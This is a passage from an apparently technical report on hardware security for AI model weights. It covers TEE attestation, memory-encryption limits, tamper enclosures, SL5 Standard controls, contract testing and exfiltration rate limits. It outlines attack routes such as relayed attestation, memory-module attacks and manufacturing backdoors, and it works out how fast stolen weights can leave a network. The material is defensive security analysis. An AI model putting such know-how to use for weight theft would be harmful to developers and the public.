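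| Data Center Execution Assurance, from *Proof of Cloud* (2025) | A cloud provider, through a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Confidential VMs on hosts with a real or virtual TPM | Adds the TPM's own flaws |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Prototype; its CCA test used an emulator |

In TEE Anchor, the organisation reads the chip's unique identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed, and issues a certificate containing it. The verifier checks the normal attestation and then confirms that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. An attacker who presents the organisation's public certificate with a report from another machine fails this check because the identifiers differ. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

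Sakurai, who works at the confidential-computing company Acompany, measured about 5 milliseconds of extra checking time on TDX and SGX, against 300 to 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a TPM. The difference hardly matters for key release, which a server needs only when it starts. The better argument for TEE Anchor is that it adds no second piece of security hardware that could have flaws.

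Sakurai also claims that a verifier can confirm a machine is somewhere physical attacks are infeasible. But the certificate proves only which organisation registered the chip, not where the chip is now, and a stolen server keeps its certificate until the organisation notices the theft. Sakurai's threat model excludes chips compromised before delivery and insiders with access to the machines. To address the compromised chips, Sakurai suggests using functions such as SGX's factory reset when installing a server, so that a forger can't use platform data captured earlier.

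Shen and Qin explain that in AMD's scheme, the provider's key reaches each machine through a channel protected by the chip's own attestation key. Where an attacker can steal the secret behind the chip's key, as on Milan, the provider's key is probably no safer.

On a customer's premises, proof of ownership would truthfully identify the customer as the owner, and the customer is the party the developer distrusts.

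### Stronger memory encryption

A lasting fix would make the same data encrypt differently each time the processor writes it, and would detect old copies. Intel's desktop version of SGX did this, and Sakurai says it resisted these attacks. This approach requires the processor to keep a changing value for every block of memory, protect those values, and check them on each access. 1 TB of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte blocks.

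According to Sakurai, Intel dropped the desktop design partly because of speed. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. De Meulemeester and Wilke say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned strong memory encryption of this kind. Even if a chip maker brought it back, only new processors would have it.

De Meulemeester and Wilke say the other principled remedy is to integrate memory closely with the processor, but they object that this is inflexible and limits memory size. GPUs already work this way, since their memory shares a package with the chip. This favours designs in which only the accelerator holds readable weights. The plug-in memory modules that all four attacks targeted would then hold the weights only in encrypted form, under a key that the CPU doesn't have.

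### Enclosures that erase their secrets

Hardware security modules have been designed for decades to resist attacks by their owners. The blog Unmitigated Risk describes IBM's 4758, on sale from 1998, which could run customers' programs inside a sealed case and erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A TEE inside a general-purpose processor has no comparable tamper response, and the blog argues that it also lacks the clear physical boundary that made the older devices easy to reason about.

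A similar enclosure around an AI server would make attacks on memory modules much harder, even for a customer with unlimited time, but it would be difficult to build. Power, cooling and network connections have to pass through the case, and each opening is a possible way in. Technicians often replace failed parts, so either the enclosure has to recognise authorised repairs, which insiders could try to exploit, or the operator has to swap whole units. An oversensitive sensor would erase keys on false alarms, and each one would stop a service that spreads one model over many servers.

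Those difficulties are the case for a purpose-built device. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed a "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised hardware that guards weights against theft or misuse, among their priorities for AI security. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance, four places below confidential computing. The module resembles the weight-holding device that RAND recommended for SL5.

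The ranking shows that experts want the module, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build it soon. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand that market. The disclosure mentions testing, auditing and standards, so the company seems to have less to gain from a hardware module.

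Size is the main obstacle. A hardware security module holds keys a few dozen bytes long, whereas the largest models need many GPUs just to hold their weights. A module for weights would be either a sealed computer as powerful as a large server or a set of sealed accelerators that trust only one another. The second looks more feasible because it builds on encrypted links and on memory already inside the package. Either would take years. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and warns that they must influence accelerator designs while vendors are still working on the architecture.

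### Whether TEEs are still worth having

Sceptics can point to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, which lists attacks on TEEs in eight of the ten years from 2017 to 2026. The attacks include Foreshadow, which read protected SGX memory in 2018, three classes of attack on SGX in 2019, and CacheWarp, the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, in 2023. In March 2026 a researcher extracted an SGX root key from an Intel chip's hardware fuses, which no update can repair. Patches don't always protect the people who rely on attestation. In 2022, vulnerable platforms kept a trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

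According to the blog, vendors sold technology designed for one setting for use in another. Intel designed SGX for desktop computers, to protect films and similar content from a single user. In the cloud, strangers share the same processor, so leaks that mattered little on a desktop became practical attacks. On this view, fixing individual bugs won't end the series of attacks. Moore criticizes vendors more harshly, saying repeated breaks haven't stopped them from selling the features for uses they don't suit.

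The list is long partly because many people were looking for flaws. Vendors have fixed many of the flaws in firmware, and the attacks on memory modules are laboratory results. The blog still supports the technology and cites Signal and Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Signal uses SGX so that its own servers can't see who contacts whom, and with Private Cloud Compute, a user's device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

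Those successes only partly carry over to model weights. A break in one of Apple's servers might expose the data of the users it was serving, but a break in one inference server or rack can expose the entire model, so a thief needs to succeed only once. A protection that rarely fails may therefore be good enough for personal data but too weak for frontier weights.

It helps protect weights by changing what a thief has to do. The table compares an ordinary server, where an administrator's access is enough to steal the weights, with two kinds of attested server. The table covers attacks on memory modules, but not flaws in the TEE's software, dishonest approvers or bugs in the inference code.

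| Where the model runs | No TEE | TEE, with any genuine chip accepted | TEE, with only listed chips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Administrator's access, possibly remote | A similar server bought elsewhere, equipment for under $1,000, the encrypted file and a login to the key service | Hands-on access to a listed server, past the developer's guards |
| Rented cloud | Administrator's access, possibly remote | The same | Hands-on access to a listed server, for example through a technician |
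| Customer's premises | The customer already has it | The customer already has it | The customer already has it |

Without a list of chips, a skilled thief may be able to defeat a TEE for little more than the price of one server. With a list, a theft that could have been done remotely requires someone in the building, which is a large improvement where the building is well guarded. Either way, the TEE still stops a hacker who has administrator rights but no stolen key. On a customer's premises, it protects the weights against a customer who lacks the skill to attack the hardware or fears the consequences. A developer should decide which models it is willing to place there with that limit in mind.

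## Writing hardware requirements into contracts and having them checked

Intel and AMD don't promise that their processors can withstand physical attacks, and NVIDIA excludes such attacks from its reference architecture. A developer that needs stronger hardware has to write its requirements into a purchase contract and test what it receives. The SL5 Task Force drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* partly to supply such requirements, starting with those that chip makers and builders need years to meet.

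### An overlay on NIST's catalogue

The Task Force built its draft on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies and many companies use. The letters in each control's code name its family, such as SC for system and communications protection, and a number in brackets marks an addition to the basic control. Many controls contain blanks that the user fills in.

An overlay fills in the blanks in security controls for one kind of system and adds guidance. For example, SC-49 requires hardware to enforce the separation between security domains but leaves the domains blank. The Task Force names them as the accelerator's protected environment and the host system, and adds that the host must not be able to override the separation, even with privileged access.

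This form lets an organisation that already follows SP 800-53 see what SL5 adds. But version 0.1 is only a partial overlay, because the Task Force started with measures that need years of planning. A supplier could therefore meet every control in version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5, so a contract should not accept compliance with version 0.1 as proof of SL5. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

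### The accelerator features and their controls

Under control SA-4, which covers purchase contracts, the Task Force lists the security features a developer should demand from an accelerator maker and refers to other controls for the details.

| Feature | Control | What the Task Force requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and key storage | SC-28(3) | The chip keeps its keys in a dedicated secure element that the host can't access, and the maker embeds an identity key during manufacturing |
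| Memory isolation | SC-49 | The accelerator itself blocks the host from memory that holds sensitive data |
| Link encryption | SC-8(1) | Accelerators encrypt all data they send each other and detect changes to it |
| Boot and firmware checks | SI-7(9), SI-7(10) | The chip records boot measurements and accepts only firmware that its maker has signed |
| Code checks | SI-7(15) | The chip runs only signed code, including the small programs that do a model's arithmetic, and the developer prevents a host from combining approved programs to leak data |
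| Attestation | IA-3 | The accelerator proves its identity and configuration to remote parties, and accelerators authenticate each other without relying on the host |
| Tamper protection | SR-9, SR-9(1) | The accelerator protects every place where data is unencrypted, and its maker guards against tampering during design and manufacturing |

Two of these rows involve different signing keys. The maker signs the firmware, but the developer has to approve the programs that run its model, so the chip also needs the developer's public key. The Task Force doesn't specify how that key gets into the chip. If a host administrator can replace it, the administrator can approve their own code. The contract should state who can install or change the key, and the attestation report should include the key's hash.

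The draft overstates the security of the identity key, which a maker might burn into the chip's fuses, by calling it the accelerator's "unforgeable identity". A researcher has extracted an SGX root key from an Intel chip's fuses. A developer also still needs its own list of approved accelerators.

Tamper protection is the hardest feature to put in a contract. The Task Force leaves the mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment and says only that the response to tampering may include erasing secrets, so a vendor could claim to comply with little more than a seal on the case. Its draft sets neither a measurable strength nor a certification level for the accelerator's tamper protection, but it is much more exact about other equipment. It requires shielded racks to weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels (a factor of 10 billion in power) between 1 kHz and 10 GHz, which a laboratory can measure,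 and it sets a minimum certification level for network encryptors.

### Wording that a test can settle

SA-4 calls for contracts to specify how strong each mechanism must be, how the supplier will show that it works, what documentation the buyer will receive and what counts as acceptable. The Task Force mostly supplies the list of features and leaves the rest to the developer. The wording on the right below is illustrative.

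| Vague requirement | Requirement that a test can settle |
|---|---|
| Supports memory isolation | A program with full control of the host tries to read every address the accelerator exposes, before and after a reset, and recovers no part of a test model |
| Supports link encryption | The signed report shows whether encryption is on for each link, and the accelerator stops sending if encryption fails |
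| Runs only signed code | The accelerator rejects a program with no signature, one with the wrong signature, and an old version that the developer has withdrawn |
| Supports attestation | The maker supplies signed reference values for every fixed measurement no later than the firmware they describe |
| Resists tampering | An independent laboratory with an agreed budget and period can't recover a test key or test weights from a running accelerator |

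A contract can also set deadlines. NIST's discussion of SA-4 mentions notification and timing requirements for support, maintenance and updates. A developer could require the hardware maker to report a flaw within a fixed number of days and to supply the fix and new reference values together. Without the second requirement, the developer might have to choose between running vulnerable firmware and accepting measurements it can't check.

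The contract also has to cover the maker's suppliers. SR-3(3) requires a main contractor to pass its security obligations on to its subcontractors. For an accelerator, these could include the companies that make its memory, package the chip and assemble the board. The Task Force also wants developers to look at fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, though a buyer would find it difficult to check companies that far up the chain without a direct contract.

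### Testing a sample before acceptance

Control SR-5(2) requires an assessment before an organisation selects, accepts, modifies or updates a component. For accelerators, the Task Force tells developers to test a sample for three things:

- **Memory isolation.** The tester acts as a hostile host and confirms that the host can't read protected memory.
- **Attestation.** The accelerator produces valid signed evidence. A useful test would also change the firmware or settings and check that the evidence changes.
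- **Firmware verification.** The tester offers the accelerator unsigned code and confirms that the accelerator rejects it.

These tests don't cover key storage, link encryption or tamper protection, so a developer would have to add its own tests for them. Tamper tests are likely to destroy the chips, and several buyers could share the cost of one laboratory study.

Guo and Tomlinson (2026) suggest another test in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft. They warn that an accelerator may not clear its memory properly after a task, so that the next user can read what remains. A tester could fill the memory with a known pattern, reset the accelerator and look for the pattern. NVIDIA says its GPUs wipe their memory on reset in confidential mode, and the test would check this on the delivered hardware.

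The Task Force doesn't give a sample size. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 accelerators and tests 100 chosen at random:

- **A common fault.** If 5 percent have a debugging port open, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 percent.
- **One altered chip.** If an attacker has modified a single accelerator, the chance that it is in the sample is 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1 percent.

Checking a sample is therefore a good way to find faults in the design or production process, which affect many chips, but a poor way to find sabotage of a few. To reduce the risk of sabotage, the developer can attest every accelerator when it arrives. The draft also calls for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Neither attestation nor inspection is certain to detect a sabotaged chip. The Task Force warns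 that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections, and such a chip could still sign genuine attestation evidence.

The developer should repeat the tests before installing new firmware. An update can change how the accelerator enforces isolation, so the results from the original delivery no longer show that isolation works.

### Reaching chip makers before the design is fixed

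A dedicated key store or an encryption engine on each link has to be in a chip's design by tapeout, when the chip maker sends the finished design to the factory. Afterwards, the maker can update firmware but can't add circuits to that chip. The Task Force therefore tells developers to state their requirements while the vendor is still working on the architecture, and warns that they can't influence a product roadmap retroactively.

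The Task Force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029 but lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist by then. NVIDIA presented its Vera Rubin rack at the CES trade show in January 2026, two months before the Task Force published its draft. If that rack lacks a required circuit, a contract signed now can't add it, so the developer has to ask for it in a later generation.

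Developers also have limited bargaining power because there are few AI hardware vendors, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). A shared standard could help, since a chip maker has more reason to add a feature if several large customers request the same one. Companies that design their own accelerators, such as Google and Amazon, can give the requirements directly to their engineers, but they are then checking their own chips.

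A contract for existing hardware can require written answers to unresolved questions, such as what the H100's open registers do and which component holds the NVLink keys. The Task Force's alternative to new chip features is to merge a model's operations into a few large programs, which it says may make the developer's software more complex.

### The limit on data leaving the enclosure

The Task Force places the systems that handle weights in what it calls Weight Enclaves, which are isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) all take place in an enclave, where only tested and signed code can run.

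Hardware must also limit how fast data can leave each enclave. The limit works whether or not anyone notices the theft, so it still protects the weights if an attacker has defeated the accelerator's isolation and every monitoring system. The Task Force gives no figure and leaves each developer to calculate one from the size of its model:

maximum rate in bits per second = 8 × size of the weights in bytes ÷ minimum time in seconds

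For a model of 1 TB:

- **With an ordinary 10 Gbit/s link:** 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, so the weights leave in about 13 minutes.
- **To make the theft take a year:** 8 × 10¹² ÷ 31.5 million seconds = about 254,000 bits per second, so the limit must be about 250 kbit/s.
- **At RAND's example of 5 percent of the weights a year:** the limit would be about 12.7 kbit/s.

A limit of 250 kbit/s leaves some room for useful work. At about 4 bytes per token of text, the link can carry roughly 7,900 tokens per second. That is the combined output of four or five B200 GPUs at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured with a nine-billion-parameter model. RAND's example would allow only about 400 tokens per second.

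The design assumes, as the Task Force states, that the weights are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where they are not, the developer needs other controls. At an estimated 4 bytes per token, 1 TB is about 250 billion tokens, so a service that sends out more than that in a year can't use a one-year limit. A public service producing a million tokens per second would need 32 Mbit/s, and a thief using the whole link could take 1 TB in about three days.

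The assumption is more plausible for the use the Task Force has in mind, a company that uses its models mainly for internal research. Such a company can strip a model's reasoning text from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send out short experiment plans for weaker models to carry out elsewhere. It can also move a system that needs a lot of data into the enclave.

Several details could make a limit weaker than it looks:

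- **Compression.** A thief may accept a less precise copy. At half the bits per parameter, the 1 TB model shrinks to 500 GB and leaves in six months.
- **Several enclaves.** If four enclaves hold the same model and each has a one-year limit, a thief who controls all four can take a quarter from each in three months.
- **Keys.** A data key still leaves in about a millisecond, so the limit doesn't help if the thief already has the encrypted file.

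Protecting the encryption key matters because the Task Force requires developers to make larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and anyone who steals a drive in transit needs only the key to read it. The developer should therefore send the key separately and make sure that nobody who handles the drive can obtain it. The draft already requires two people, including at least one custodian with the highest clearance, to authorise operations on weights.

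The limit would also change how developers train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres with dedicated fibre so that several sites can train one model together. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves in different buildings can't connect directly over a network. The Task Force suggests that sites might exchange training updates once a day on physical media, but calls this speculative and says such training may be infeasible.

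NIST has not gone as far. Guo and Tomlinson mention that operators can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing traffic at some high-security data centres, but they present this as an option and don't suggest a specific limit.

### Open questions and self-certification

The Task Force published its draft with a list of problems it has not solved. These affect the hardware and its surroundings most directly:

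- How low the outbound limit should be for a given model and attacker.
- Whether a state could break into long-distance links between sites even if two encryptors from different makers protect each one.
- Whether encryptors certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 are strong enough. The US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies stronger ones, but only the government and its contractors can buy them.
- Whether an enclave needs its own rack, its own room or its own building.

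The draft takes its building rules from ICD 705, which relies on a government official to accredit each room. The Task Force instead has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the site, and asks whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides less than an outside inspection, because that person works for the company that wants the site to open. The approval covers only the building. For the accelerators, the draft relies on the developer's sample tests and names no outside certifier.

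Getting companies to adopt Security Level 5 (SL5) may be harder than solving any of the technical problems. A network with no outside connections and a rule that nobody works alone would slow research, and a company in a close race could settle for a weaker arrangement and still call it SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the SL5 Task Force, predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

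The draft has some support inside the industry. Its acknowledgments include senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, although the Task Force notes that a contribution does not mean endorsement. Nobody on the list, which was still unfinished in March, gave NVIDIA or AMD as an employer. Chip providers sit on the Task Force's executive track, but the draft contains no commitment from any of them to build the features.

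The SL5 standard's version number alone doesn't identify its text. The web edition is labelled version 0.1 but was last updated on 4 June 2026, three months after the first release (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). A contract should therefore include a copy of the controls it relies on, so that a later edit can't change what the supplier agreed to.

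### NIST's own overlays

NIST is writing its own set of overlays for AI but has published much less. In August 2025 it released a concept paper for a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* explains that the project was renamed on 20 October 2026 to comply with an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not alter its earlier documents, so buyers will see both names.

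NIST plans overlays for organisations that use generative AI assistants, organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, systems with one AI agent, systems with several agents, and AI developers. It lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. The overlay for developers looks the most relevant to frontier weights, but the first detailed outline, which NIST released in January 2026, covers predictive models.

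In that outline, NIST (2026) proposes to assume that an organisation already applies the "moderate" set of controls in SP 800-53B, which groups controls by the harm a failure would cause. NIST asked for comments on this assumption. The moderate set is a low starting point for protecting weights that a hostile state wants to steal, though it may suit a company that fine-tunes a model to forecast sales. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the "high" set for AI training centres.

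The timetable has slipped. According to ADTmag (2025), NIST planned to release the first draft overlay in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. The project page, as updated on 20 October, listed the concept paper and the outline but no draft overlay.

In a separate NIST project on data centres, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. They intend their analysis as a basis for future guidelines and list model theft among the main threats. They describe hardware protection only in general terms, writing that confidential computing keeps data encrypted and isolated from operators, operating systems and hackers. Today's products deliver less than this, as the H100's apparently unencrypted memory and the TEE.fail attack show.

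| Document | State | What it contains on weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard for AI Security | Version 0.1, March 2026, updated in June | Specific demands on accelerators, networks and buildings |
| NIST's COSIS overlays | Concept paper and one outline by October 2026 | Weights named as a component to protect, with no draft overlay yet |
| NIST's AI Data Center Security Analysis | First public draft, July 2026; comments closed on 25 September | Theft named as a threat, with a short general account of confidential computing |

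For now, a developer that wants contract language for accelerators has to start from the SL5 draft, even if it is aiming for a lower security level. It can leave out the most expensive controls, such as shielded racks, and keep the features in SA-4.

### What laboratories can certify today

A buyer doesn't have to test everything itself, because several established schemes let outsiders check parts of a system.

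| Scheme | Who checks | What the result covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Accredited laboratories, with certificates from the US and Canadian governments | A specific version of a cryptographic module, at one of four levels | Everything outside the module, usually including the memory that holds the weights |
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratories, with certificates from national agencies | A product, tested against a written statement of its security claims | Any attack that the statement excludes |
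| Open Compute Project's firmware reviews | Security firms that the project has approved | A specific firmware release for a specific device | The chip's hardware, and how the device works with the rest of the server |

FIPS 140-3 certificates are most useful for equipment that mainly encrypts data or stores keys. The Task Force requires the encryptors between sites to meet at least Level 3, which adds protection against someone who opens the device. A developer can require the same level for the HSM that wraps its data keys. An accelerator maker might also certify the part of its chip that holds identity keys, but the certificate would not show that the accelerator keeps the host out of its memory.

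A FIPS certificate also applies only to particular versions. When the maker fixes a flaw, the new firmware may need to be validated again, and the developer has to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. For weights that attackers are actively trying to steal, the repaired version is usually better, so the contract should allow it and give the maker a deadline for getting the new certificate.

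Under Common Criteria, a vendor can write its own statement of what the laboratory will test. A protection profile prevents vendors from choosing tests that are easy to pass, but as of October 2025 ANSSI knew of none for remote, attested execution. A processor maker could therefore get a confidential-computing product certified while excluding physical attacks from the evaluation. The buyer should read the assumptions in the vendor's statement before relying on the certificate.

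Under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme, approved firms review a device's firmware and publish a short report that includes a hash of the reviewed version. During attestation, a verifier can compare that hash with the measurement the device reports. If the two cover the same data, a match shows the developer that the device is running the reviewed version. The method suits network cards and management controllers, whose makers often publish little about their code. The review doesn't prove that the firmware is free of flaws, and the vendor pays for it.

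### What official texts ask for

The main European text is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary and says the European Commission released its three chapters on 10 July 2025. CSET considers the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

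Signatories agree that the chapter is "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (European Commission, 2025), so NVIDIA, AMD and the companies that rent out servers have no duties under it in those roles. Signatories also agree that assessing and reducing risks should take account of the system around a model, including "the computing resources available at inference". A developer that signs the Code and depends on outside hardware therefore has to write its security requirements into its contract with the chip maker or cloud provider.

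The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for, in Guo and Tomlinson's words, "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The plan also encourages developers to publish open-weight models. Those need no protection against copying, so the confidentiality part of any new standard would matter mainly for closed models.

NIST is responding to the plan in stages, and announced a workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, for 22 and 23 July 2026 as part of its effort to develop the standards. The agenda (NIST, 2026) listed Lisa Thiergart on the SL5 overlay, Jair Aguirre of RAND on an "SL3 standard", Bennett Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a framework for data-centre security, and speakers from Qualcomm and Hewlett Packard Enterprise on trusted execution. A standard for SL3 would suit more companies than one for SL5, but RAND's SL3 benchmark does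 not include confidential computing, so the standard might contain nothing on attested accelerators.

Four days after the workshop ended, NIST opened its data-centre draft for comment. In it, Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge "a lack of established standards, guidelines, and best practices" for AI data centres. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power systems, supply chain and staff to a related project. Once final, it will be voluntary guidance for private companies. A developer can cite it to explain why a feature matters, but can't yet use it to show that an accelerator complies.

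The Foundation for American Innovation found similar gaps in older standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53 itself, which it concluded were not designed for AI training. These standards often have no category for weights or for checkpoints, the copies saved during a training run. Data moving between accelerators also bypasses the points where an ordinary data centre would inspect traffic. A cloud provider's SOC 2 report can therefore be accurate and still give a developer little information about the security of its weights.

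### No certificate for a whole attested system

None of these schemes covers a complete attested accelerator system, in which the processors, the accelerators, the links between them, the verifier and the key service work together. A buyer could have a FIPS certificate for the HSM, a Common Criteria certificate for the processor and a firmware review for the network card, and still not know whether the key service would send the weights to the right machine.

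The GPU in the TEE.fail attack worked as designed, so a certificate for the GPU alone would have been accurate. The weakness was in the processor's memory and in the connection between the two chips' reports, and a laboratory that tests one product at a time might never examine that connection.

A certificate for a whole rack would also be hard to maintain. A rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs has many kinds of firmware from several suppliers, and each update could require a new evaluation. A scheme might instead certify a design together with the rules for changing it, so the operator could install tested updates without a new evaluation. Someone would still have to decide which updates qualify, and the chip makers would have to share details they now keep private.

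Until such a scheme exists, the developer has to commission the system test itself. It should hire testers who did not build the system and give them the access a hostile administrator would have. The testers should try to obtain a test key, for example by relaying evidence from another server, booting old firmware, attaching an unapproved GPU, or turning off encryption on a link. The contract has to secure their right to do this, because a cloud provider may forbid attacks on its hosts and a chip maker may restrict what testers can publish.
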